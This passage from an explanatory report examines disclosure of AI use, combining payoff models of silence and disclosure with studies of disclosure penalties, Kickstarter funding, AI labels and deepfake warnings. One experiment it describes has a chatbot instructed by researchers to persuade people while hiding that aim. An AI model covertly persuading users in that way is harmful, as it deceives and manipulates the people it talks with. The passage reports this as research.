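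People can also lose something by disclosing. Suppose each of the five illustrators loses 25 by disclosing anything. The one worth 100 still discloses, since the remaining 75 is better than the 60 she would get by staying silent. The one worth 80 does too, since 55 is better than 50. But the third would have 35 after disclosing and can get 40 by staying silent, so three of the five stay silent. For AI use, the loss comes mainly from the disclosure penalty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The penalty may fall hardest on people who used only a little AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* notes complaints from game developers that Steam's label attracts bad reviews however small AI's part was. If audiences treat all AI use alike, an illustrator whose picture is worth 80 can't get 80 for it by disclosing.

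Finally, audiences do not always treat silence as a warning. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. In theory, unravelling should continue until only senders with the worst possible news stay silent. In the experiment, senders revealed good news but withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

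If buyers in the illustrator example never learn to lower their offer and always pay 60 for a picture when its illustrator discloses nothing, the illustrators with pictures worth 40 and 20 have no reason to disclose. The loss then falls on buyers, who pay 120 for two pictures worth a total of 60.

Zhu and Molnar ran a closer test for AI. They asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, and some that they could not know which. The rest received no information about AI. A reader who takes the uncertainty into account should form an impression that is a weighted average:

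*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub> *I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub> *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is the impression of someone known to have written the message, *I*<sub>AI</sub> is the impression of someone known to have used AI, and the *p* terms are the probabilities of each case. If a human writer would score 6 and an AI user 3, and half of all senders use AI, the sender of an unlabelled message should score 4.5.

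In the experiment, however, people who heard nothing about AI judged senders almost exactly as if they knew a human had written the message. Even those reminded that the sender might have used AI judged too generously. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The result suggests that widespread AI use is not enough to make people suspect it, although the emails were hypothetical and readers may have become more suspicious since the paper appeared in January 2025.

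One alternative to compulsory disclosure is to teach audiences to be more sceptical. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". This would be difficult for AI, because the receivers in the laboratory needed repeated feedback, whereas someone who reads an unlabelled email seldom finds out who or what wrote it. More suspicion would also hurt people who had used no AI and could not prove it.

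### Why everyone might stay silent

Unravelling can fail even if everyone would be better off with disclosure. The business scholar Cornelia Walther argues that the disclosure penalty makes silence the rational choice for a self-interested worker, although undisclosed use damages trust when people eventually discover it. This is a collective-action problem, in effect a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

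Suppose ten illustrators sell through the same website and all use some AI. Each time one of them discloses this, buyers trust the website a little more, which is worth 1 to every illustrator, including the one who disclosed. But that illustrator also loses 4 in sales. If all ten disclose, each gains 10 from the extra trust and loses 4 in sales, for a net gain of 6. If none of them discloses, each gets 0, so all ten would prefer everyone disclosing to no one disclosing.

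Even so, each illustrator does better by staying silent. One who stays silent while the other nine disclose gets 9 instead of 6. One who discloses alone gets 1 minus 4, a loss of 3. Whatever the others do, silence saves 4 and gives up only 1, so it is better by 3. A promise to disclose would not help, because each illustrator would gain by breaking it.

An enforced rule changes this calculation. Suppose the penalty for concealing AI use is 10 and the enforcer catches half of those who conceal it. The expected penalty is 5, more than the 3 an illustrator gains by staying silent, so all ten disclose and each gets 6. No one is penalized, and the illustrators themselves would vote for the rule.

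Suppose the enforcer catches only one in ten violators. The expected penalty falls to 1, so staying silent is again more profitable for anyone who cares only about money. Three of the illustrators obey anyway, because they respect the law or dislike deceiving people. Their disclosures are worth 3 to everyone, but each of the three also loses 4.

| Situation | Each person who discloses | Each person who stays silent |
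|---|---|---|
| No rule, nobody discloses | – | 0 |
| No rule, nine disclose | 5 | 9 |
| Rule catches half, everyone discloses | 6 | – |
| Rule catches one in ten, three disclose | −1 | 2 on average |

The weak rule moves money from the three honest illustrators who obey it to the seven who break it, leaving the three worse off than they would have been with no rule and no disclosure.

A larger penalty could make up for poor detection. If only one concealer in ten is caught, any penalty above 30 would leave concealers worse off on average than if they had disclosed. But people who used no AI can also be wrongly accused, and a higher penalty would do them more harm. It is hard for them to prove that they used no AI, and this both stops unravelling and makes a disclosure rule hard to enforce fairly.

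### Who would conceal AI under a rule?

The ten illustrators all face the same cost, but in practice some audiences mind AI more than others. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build this into a mathematical model of a platform that requires creators to disclose AI content. Leaving aside production costs and the platform's commission, a creator who uses AI compares two amounts:

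- disclosing brings *fv*;
- concealing brings *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* on average.

AI content has quality *v* and keeps a fraction *f* of its value once the audience knows about the AI. The platform detects concealed AI with probability *β*. Creators who are caught lose more of their audience's trust, which multiplies the remaining value by *k*, and incur a penalty *p*.

Wu and colleagues use *v* = 1, a detection rate of 0.6 and *k* = 0.8 in their illustrations. With these values and no penalty, a creator who uses AI will disclose it only if the audience still values the content at least 77% as much after learning about the AI. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 54%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 19%. Under a weak rule, most disclosures therefore come from creators whose audiences hardly mind AI, and creators who use AI are least likely to tell the audiences that mind it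 most.

Wu and colleagues also find that a profit-seeking platform would not always want strict enforcement. The most profitable penalty for the platform is high while AI content is poor, falls as the content improves, and eventually reaches zero, because by then penalties mostly reduce the value of content that earns the platform money. This somewhat supports the view that the law should not leave disclosure entirely to platforms.

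Their results for creators are less favourable to compulsion. In the model, a mandatory rule always makes AI use more transparent but always lowers creators' total profit. The ten illustrators in the earlier example all gain from a well-enforced rule because they share the benefit of greater trust in the platform as a whole, which Wu and colleagues' equations for creators' earnings do not include. The argument that creators should want compulsion depends on that benefit being large. If each disclosure were worth only 0.3 to every illustrator instead of 1, each would lose 1 if all of them disclosed, and they would have good reason to oppose a rule. The case for one would then have to rest on what readers and buyers gain.

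Partial compliance may also mislead the audience. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some items made the items without warnings more believable, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. If AI labels have the same effect, people who disclose their AI use make undisclosed AI content more believable. The evidence is mixed, however, since Wu and colleagues cite a study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation did not become more credible.

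Walther would rather change the culture than rely on surveillance, and compares disclosure to academic integrity, which Walther considers more important than plagiarism-detection software. In the illustrator example, this would work if disclosure became so ordinary that buyers stopped reacting to it. If the loss from disclosing fell from 4 to 0.5, even an illustrator who was the only one to disclose would have a net gain of 0.5, and the website wouldn't need a penalty.

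## What does disclosure cost the people who disclose?

How much people lose by disclosing AI use depends on the audience, the kind of work and how much of it AI did, although the payoff example gave every illustrator the same loss. Researchers have looked for a penalty in trust, money and judgments of character, and most have found one. Its size varies widely, and a few audiences seem not to impose it.

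### Lost trust

The business scholars Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

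Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output, but trust still fell. It fell even among participants who used AI often. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that trust also fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved.

Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, University of Arizona, 2025) suggests that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a preliminary experiment with 60 people, in which trust fell further when other people revealed that AI was involved than when the system itself did.

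Whether disclosing is better for someone's reputation than staying silent depends on how likely they are to be found out. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 40% if the client found out anyway. On average, the designer loses less trust by staying silent if the chance of being found out is below one half. AI detectors are unreliable, so someone who cares only about their own reputation may reasonably decide to say nothing.

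Schilke and Reimann studied why trust falls in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the others saw no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the disclosure group and 2.81 in the other group, a moderate gap of 0.46 standard deviations. The disclosure group also thought that the director was less authentic and less committed to the job, and that the director's way of working was less typical.

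Schilke and Reimann think an unusual practice first puts people on alert, and they then begin to question the effort and sincerity of the person using it. However, they measured these reactions without manipulating each one separately, so the experiment can't establish the order. A dismissal letter is also a case where people especially expect personal care.

The comparison group in this experiment had no particular reason to think about AI. The measured penalty is therefore how much someone loses by disclosing AI use rather than being assumed to have worked alone. For someone who did use AI, part of that loss is credit they had not earned.

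### Lost money

Disclosure can reduce sales. In an experiment Luo and colleagues published in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers, but purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation. This is a weak argument against laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves, since it suggests that most of those sales depended on customers not knowing they were talking to a chatbot.

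The best evidence on individual creators comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to creative projects, usually in return for the finished product. On 29 August 2023 Kickstarter began requiring creators to say whether and how they had used AI, and it shows their answers on the project page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) covers 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024.

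The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. For example, if AI projects typically raised $1,000 before the rule and $500 after it, while other projects went from $1,000 to $800, the assumption is that AI projects would also have seen a 20% drop, to $800, without the rule. The estimated effect of the rule would then be the difference between $800 and $500, a 37.5% reduction.

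In the real data, the gap was 39.8% for funds raised and 23.9% for the number of backers. AI projects also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal, and a Kickstarter project that misses its goal receives no money.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. They followed similar trends in the year before it, but something else could have affected AI projects at about the same time, such as backers tiring of AI products or creators rushing out weaker ones.

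The way Wang and Liang identified AI projects is a bigger concern. They searched each project's title and description for 132 terms: 75 standard technical terms, 27 taken from creators' descriptions and 30 names of AI models. They counted a project as AI if it matched any one of them. The search found 97% of the projects that disclosed AI use (1,185 of 1,220), but it could also pick up projects that did not use AI in the way the rule covers. For example, a game would have matched if its description said it contained no ChatGPT artwork.

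Many projects in the AI group seem to have disclosed nothing. About 15% of all projects matched a search term. If that share was the same after the rule, roughly 3,000 of the 20,514 later projects matched, and well under half of those included a disclosure. The 39.8% figure is therefore an average for projects that mentioned AI, not the loss to a creator who disclosed it.

The mix of projects may also have changed. Before the rule, the search could find only creators who chose to mention AI, so those who hid it ended up in the comparison group. Afterwards, the AI group may have gained creators who disclosed reluctantly and whose projects differed from those of the earlier enthusiasts. Wang and Liang adjusted for differences such as category, funding goal, campaign length and the creator's past successes, but these don't capture the quality of an idea.

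The study also included a check that did not rely on keywords. It matched each project that disclosed AI with a similar project from before the rule, and did the same for projects that disclosed no AI. The estimates from these 4,880 projects imply even larger falls, of about 63% in funds and 47% in backers. Matching accounts for some changes in the mix of projects, but it doesn't ensure that the earlier projects had used AI. The larger estimates may therefore combine the effect of disclosing AI with the effect of using it. The study is good evidence that the rule hurt AI projects, but much weaker evidence of the size of the harm.

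### How wording changes the loss

Kickstarter projects that disclosed AI raised less when AI produced most of the output than when it played a supporting part. Specific, sincere disclosures were associated with smaller losses, and very enthusiastic ones with larger losses. Creators who write good disclosures may also be better at running campaigns, so Wang and Liang tested the wording separately by showing people different versions of real disclosures and asking them to rate their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

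| Feature of the disclosure | Average willingness when low | Average willingness when high |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI involvement | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Clear and specific explanation | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Personal and honest tone | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Very positive tone | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Participants judged creators less competent when AI did more of the work. An enthusiastic tone made them suspect "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI. Each comparison used fewer than 70 people, so the effect sizes are rough. Every version disclosed AI use, so the results show how creators can reduce the harm from disclosing, but not that a well-written disclosure does as well as saying nothing.

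More detailed disclosure does not help in every setting. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version reduced trust and subscriptions, although readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure. Perhaps details reassure a backer that the creator can deliver a product, while a news reader takes a long statement as a warning about accuracy. The study had only 40 readers, so the difference between the two settings needs more testing.

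### Apologies and other personal messages

AI help matters differently when a message is meant to show the sender's feelings. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two studies with 399 people in total. In the first, participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, John. The event drew harsh criticism, and John then sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message.

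Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. Khadpe and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score:

*V* = *R*<sub>warm</sub> / (*R*<sub>warm</sub> + *R*<sub>cold</sub>)

If someone rates a warm person's likelihood of sending a message at 8 and a cold person's at 2, the score is 0.8, so the message is strong evidence of warmth. Equal ratings give 0.5, so the message isn't evidence either way. The AI label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of John's warmth when he thanked the participant or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed them.

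The penalty therefore falls on people who send kind messages. Disclosing that AI helped write an apology takes away part of what the apology was meant to convey. An office worker who mentions that AI polished a routine email may lose little, because nobody was reading it to judge their character.

### Where the penalty is small or absent

Disclosure seems to hurt creative writing less than it hurts Kickstarter projects. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments on news with more than 4,000 participants, in which an "AI-generated" label reduced trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage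 points, whether the story was true or false.

Writers can also lose credit for work they did themselves. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers attributed less ownership to writers who had used AI only for editing than to writers who had used no AI. Some respondents to the survey by Wei and colleagues feared that mentioning AI would hide their own contribution, and this finding supports that fear.

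The clearest exception concerns research papers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with some background in machine learning or related subjects to rate paper abstracts. Some abstracts were the human originals, some were AI-edited versions of them, and some were entirely AI-written. One group knew which was which, and the other had to guess.

| Abstract | Trust when readers had to guess | Trust when readers knew |
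|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source trusted AI-edited abstracts about as much as human-written ones. When they later saw all three labeled versions side by side, they strongly preferred the AI-edited one.

Trust in human-written abstracts also rose, so readers may have preferred knowing the source to guessing it. The guessing group also had to think about AI, unlike people who read an unlabelled email without considering whether AI was involved. Trust in fully AI-written abstracts barely rose. These figures therefore do not show that disclosing AI earns trust, but they do suggest that readers who accept AI editing as a normal part of the job may not penalise it, at least when they know the source of everything they read.

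That fits earlier research described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, in which people trusted AI-written content less when they believed that only some of the material in front of them was AI-made. Wang and Liang also cite a study of short videos in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. Viewers may be more accepting of AI in entertainment because they risk little if it does a poor job.

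### Who has most to lose

People who write in a second language often benefit more from AI help, so they have more to lose by disclosing it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political issues, then edited AI versions until these reflected their views. Other people read both kinds without knowing that AI was involved. The odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high for the AI-assisted paragraphs. These paragraphs also made readers think the writers were better educated.

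In a separate experiment, 802 readers each had 20 pence per round and could give some of it to the author of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return. Readers gave authors of AI-assisted paragraphs 1.56 pence more on average, a sign of greater trust. AI help also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph had made a weak one. Writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points out of 100 in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained only about 3.

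Someone who uses AI silently therefore often has an advantage that disclosure might remove or reverse. The advantage is likely to be largest for people whose unaided writing would count against them. This makes Baronchelli's worry about researchers who aren't native English speakers more plausible but does not prove it. Röttger and colleagues did not tell readers about the AI, so they did not measure what second-language writers lose by disclosing.

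Some of these writers may be suspected of using AI even if they don't. One reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study thought a non-native English speaker had written a human-written abstract, then decided that its structure pointed to AI. The comment illustrates how readers can mistake unusual English for machine writing, though a single comment can't show how often this happens.

Disclosing AI use could also lead disabled writers to reveal a disability they would rather keep private. Someone with dyslexia may use AI for help that once came from a spellchecker or a friend, and someone who finds typing painful may use it to turn short notes into full sentences. If they disclose the tool, people may ask why they needed it, and an honest answer would mention the disability. None of the experiments described above measured the penalty for disabled writers separately, so the size of this burden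 is unclear. The EU's exemption for grammar correction and light polishing would cover some of these writers, but not those who need AI to draft whole sentences.

### Should people answer for their tools?

Some people object to disclosure rules because they think writers should answer for their words, not their tools. An author is at fault for a false claim in a report whether it came from AI, an assistant or the author's own memory. Few readers expect a list of the dictionaries, spellcheckers and friends who helped. On this view, a rule that singles out AI exposes people to prejudice for choosing a lawful method, and may push them towards slower or worse ways of working.

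The objection is strongest when the audience can judge the work itself. A reviewer can test a software patch, and under the Linux kernel's rules a human is already responsible for it, although code credited to AI has had a mixed reception. The objection is also strong when the penalty is plainly unfair. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when AI had only proofread the work, and an audience can infer very little about an author's ability from that.

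The argument that people need not disclose AI use if they take responsibility for the words is much weaker when readers treat the words as evidence about the writer, as they do with an apology, a job application or a student's essay. An employer who wants to know how well an applicant writes learns less from a letter that AI drafted, even if the applicant stands by every sentence.

The objection also does not justify a direct lie. A person may be free to keep quiet about a tool, as they are about many other details of their work, but that does not make it acceptable to deny using it when a client asks.

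### A reason for compulsion and against it

The disclosure penalty is a reason not to require disclosure, because a rule would make people act against their own interests. It is also the main reason people won't disclose voluntarily, so both supporters and opponents of mandatory disclosure can cite Wang and Liang's results.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on why the audience reacts. If customers hang up because they do not want to discuss a purchase with a machine, they are making the choice that disclosure was supposed to give them, and a legislator should give the seller's loss little weight. If readers mark down a good abstract because AI corrected its grammar, the penalty is harder to justify, especially if the author had no other affordable way to get help.

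The effect on people who disclose also depends on enforcement, since a weakly enforced rule leaves honest people worse off, as in the payoff example. Schilke and Reimann give the same warning about mandates and suggest presenting AI use as a normal part of the job when introducing one. They leave open whether society would benefit from a barrier that slows AI adoption.

A rule requiring more detail might reduce some of the unfairness. Kickstarter asks creators to explain what AI did, and specific explanations reduced the loss there. But Prajod's results suggest that longer statements may not help in every setting.

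### Will the penalty shrink?

Schilke and Reimann expect that the penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as such use becomes more common. They argue that people react to disclosure because AI use seems unusual, so routine use should make them less likely to start questioning a person's effort and sincerity. Their warehouse experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test change over time. Michigan Ross reports that the creative writing researchers also consider the future of the penalty an open question.

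Familiarity with AI alone does not seem to remove the penalty for disclosure. Frequent AI users in the 13 experiments still trusted people less after a disclosure, and a favourable view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. On Kickstarter, AI projects were still doing worse than others in the later months of a year of compulsory disclosure. The data end in August 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

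Wider use of AI does not necessarily bring acceptance, because people can use AI themselves and still regard it as a shortcut when others do. Acceptance may also come sooner for some kinds of help than for others. The readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study had all used AI language tools, and they seemed comfortable with AI editing but less so with abstracts that AI had written alone. The penalty for using AI to write an apology may last much longer, because it depends less on how unusual AI is than on how little effort using it takes.

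## Does disclosure help the people who are told?

People who disclose AI use often lose trust or money, and that loss is easier to justify if their audiences benefit. Disclosure might help an audience learn where a work came from, judge whether it is true, resist manipulation, or hold someone responsible. But one of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others. For example, someone can know that a video is fake and still think worse of the person in it.

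### Knowing where something came from

People have to notice a label before they can learn from it. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in the United States, 13 of them blind or with low vision, as they browsed AI-made posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The researchers counted how many people used each clue to a post's origin before an interviewer pointed it out.

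| Clue | Sighted people (of 15) | Blind or low-vision people (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4 | 5 |
| Creator's description | 8 | 3 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Other users' comments | 6 | 1 |
| Visible watermark | 8 | 0 |
| Platform's one-line label | 5 | 0 |
| Platform's notice inside the expanded description | 1 | 1 |
| Platform's label that alternates with other information | 1 | 0 |

The platforms' own labels did badly, but the count makes them look slightly worse than they were because most participants used laptops. At the time, YouTube's one-line label did not appear in web browsers, and Instagram's alternating label appeared only in its phone app. The alternating label also confused people who saw it. One participant said that after glancing at that spot and reading "New York", they would not look there again.

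Blind users had further problems. A screen reader reads the page aloud while the video plays, so they have to follow two voices at once. YouTube's notice had no heading that would let them jump to it. Screen readers also could not read watermarks or captions inside a video, so blind viewers would miss a visible watermark on a deepfake. Blind participants tended to prefer a spoken notice, and one wanted it before the video began.

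People who do notice a label usually believe it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Among those whose message was labeled as AI-written, 94.6% believed the label. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the label told many readers something they did not know.

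The benefit looks smaller for news photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Afterwards, people remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

A wrong label can also mislead people. *It Works When It Works* found in experiments that AI labels on political images made people think humans had played a smaller part in making the images, whether or not AI had made them. Labels therefore add to people's knowledge only if they are accurate.

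### Judging what is true

An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made an image, not whether the event it shows happened. Readers have to decide for themselves what the label implies about the claim the image accompanies, since a charity can illustrate an accurate report with a synthetic picture and a propagandist can attach a real photograph to a lie.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested the effects of labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Labels of every kind reduced belief in the post's claims, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated"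 label by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. The plain AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post.

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants to judge both true and false claims, with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But people also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have relied on the label instead of thinking about the claim.

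Text labels can do similar harm. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy whether they were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision, which suggests that a label explaining how much AI had done might cause less needless doubt.

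The evidence is mixed. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. The Debrief reports an experiment with just over 400 people in which AI labels on science posts made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that labels reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. With a sample that large, it is hard to argue that AI labels generally help people tell truth from falsehood. They mostly make people more doubtful of whatever carries them, which helps if most labelled items are false but does harm if most are true.

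### What happens to items without labels

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled content. If a platform labels some synthetic images, users may assume it has labelled all of them, and so trust an unlabelled fake more than before. Researchers call this the implied-authenticity effect. Fact-checkers' warnings on headlines can have the same effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured it in an experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

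The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.091, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Seeing some labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019. Most of that increase seems to have come from real photographs, which gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. In the larger experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic, so the effect is probably real, though its size for unlabelled AI images is uncertain.

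Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many synthetic images get a label. Suppose a feed contains 100 synthetic images and a share *s* of them carry labels. Using the figures from Germany, the average change in how authentic they seem is

−0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*)

A negative result means that people are less taken in. The table gives the total change across all 100 images.

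| Synthetic images with a label | Change from labelled images | Change from unlabelled images | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.91 | +1.71 | +0.80 |
| 30 | −2.73 | +1.33 | −1.40 |
| 50 | −4.55 | +0.95 | −3.60 |
| 90 | −8.19 | +0.19 | −8.00 |

With 10 labels, people are deceived slightly more than with none. The break-even point is about 17 labels, or about 11 if unlabelled AI images gain only 0.011 each. The calculation assumes that the gain for unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see, which is doubtful because someone who rarely sees a label has little reason to infer anything from its absence. The row of the table closest to reality depends on platforms' actual labelling rates.

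The calculation also treats all synthetic images as equally harmful, which makes labelling look better than it is. Suppose 90 of the 100 images are harmless illustrations whose makers label them, and the other ten are deepfakes whose makers do not. The net change is −8.00, which looks excellent, but all the added doubt falls on the harmless images, and each deepfake becomes a little more convincing. Labelling comes closer to this case the more it depends on creators' honesty.

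On the other hand, greater trust in unlabelled images is welcome when the images are real. Adena and colleagues found that people who thought a news picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter, even if the picture was authentic. A label for human-made images might help with both problems. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing one, because in earlier research on fact-checking, headlines labelled "verified" gained the extra trust that unlabelled headlines would otherwise have received.

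### Resisting persuasion

Gallegos and colleagues tested messages about four little-discussed policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. On average, a message moved people's support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, an AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Older people were less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by one that named a human expert, but the researchers found no such difference in the other groups they examined.

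These labels described the source as an "expert AI model", which may have made it sound reliable. An experiment in July 2026 with a plainer label had the same result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

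The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. When people could also read the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The AI label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly a third of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. The instructions revealed something most people could not have guessed. The experiment tested the instructions as a whole, so it does not show whether the chatbot's purpose, its methods or the attempt at concealment mattered most.

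Revealing a commercial motive may be less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which some participants read that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw "Sponsored" beside each one. The chatbot still succeeded 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shoppers are used to sponsored products, so the notice may have seemed routine.

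Some earlier studies suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. However, Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of political content poorly predict how much it changes their minds. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), for example, an AI label made an article seem less accurate and its policy less interesting, but did not significantly change support for the policy.

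When an AI system is used to correct a false belief, disclosure might make it less persuasive and leave more people believing something false. A medical review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, cites a study of 554 people in which conversations with an AI system reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The reduction was larger when people thought they were talking to a human.

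### Warnings on deepfakes

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether warnings reduce the influence of deepfake videos. In their second experiment, 275 people read about a fictional local official, and most then watched him apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was one. The table shows how many called the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

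| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group that saw a version with noise covering the confession, 10.4% reached the same conclusion. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Only some of the remaining influence came from people who did not believe the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received a specific warning agreed that the video was fake, and more than half of those 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

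The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people in each cell of the second experiment. Participants may also have treated the confession as part of a story, much as filmgoers accept that a character is guilty without thinking the film is real. A voter who learned that a video of a real politician was fake might discount it more.

Larger follow-up experiments support the main result. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each, run by a team that included Clark and Lewandowsky. The deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video. Telling participants that the witness had convictions for fraud lowered belief further, but the two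 together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The researchers suggest that the accusation kept its influence because nobody offered another explanation of who had been driving.

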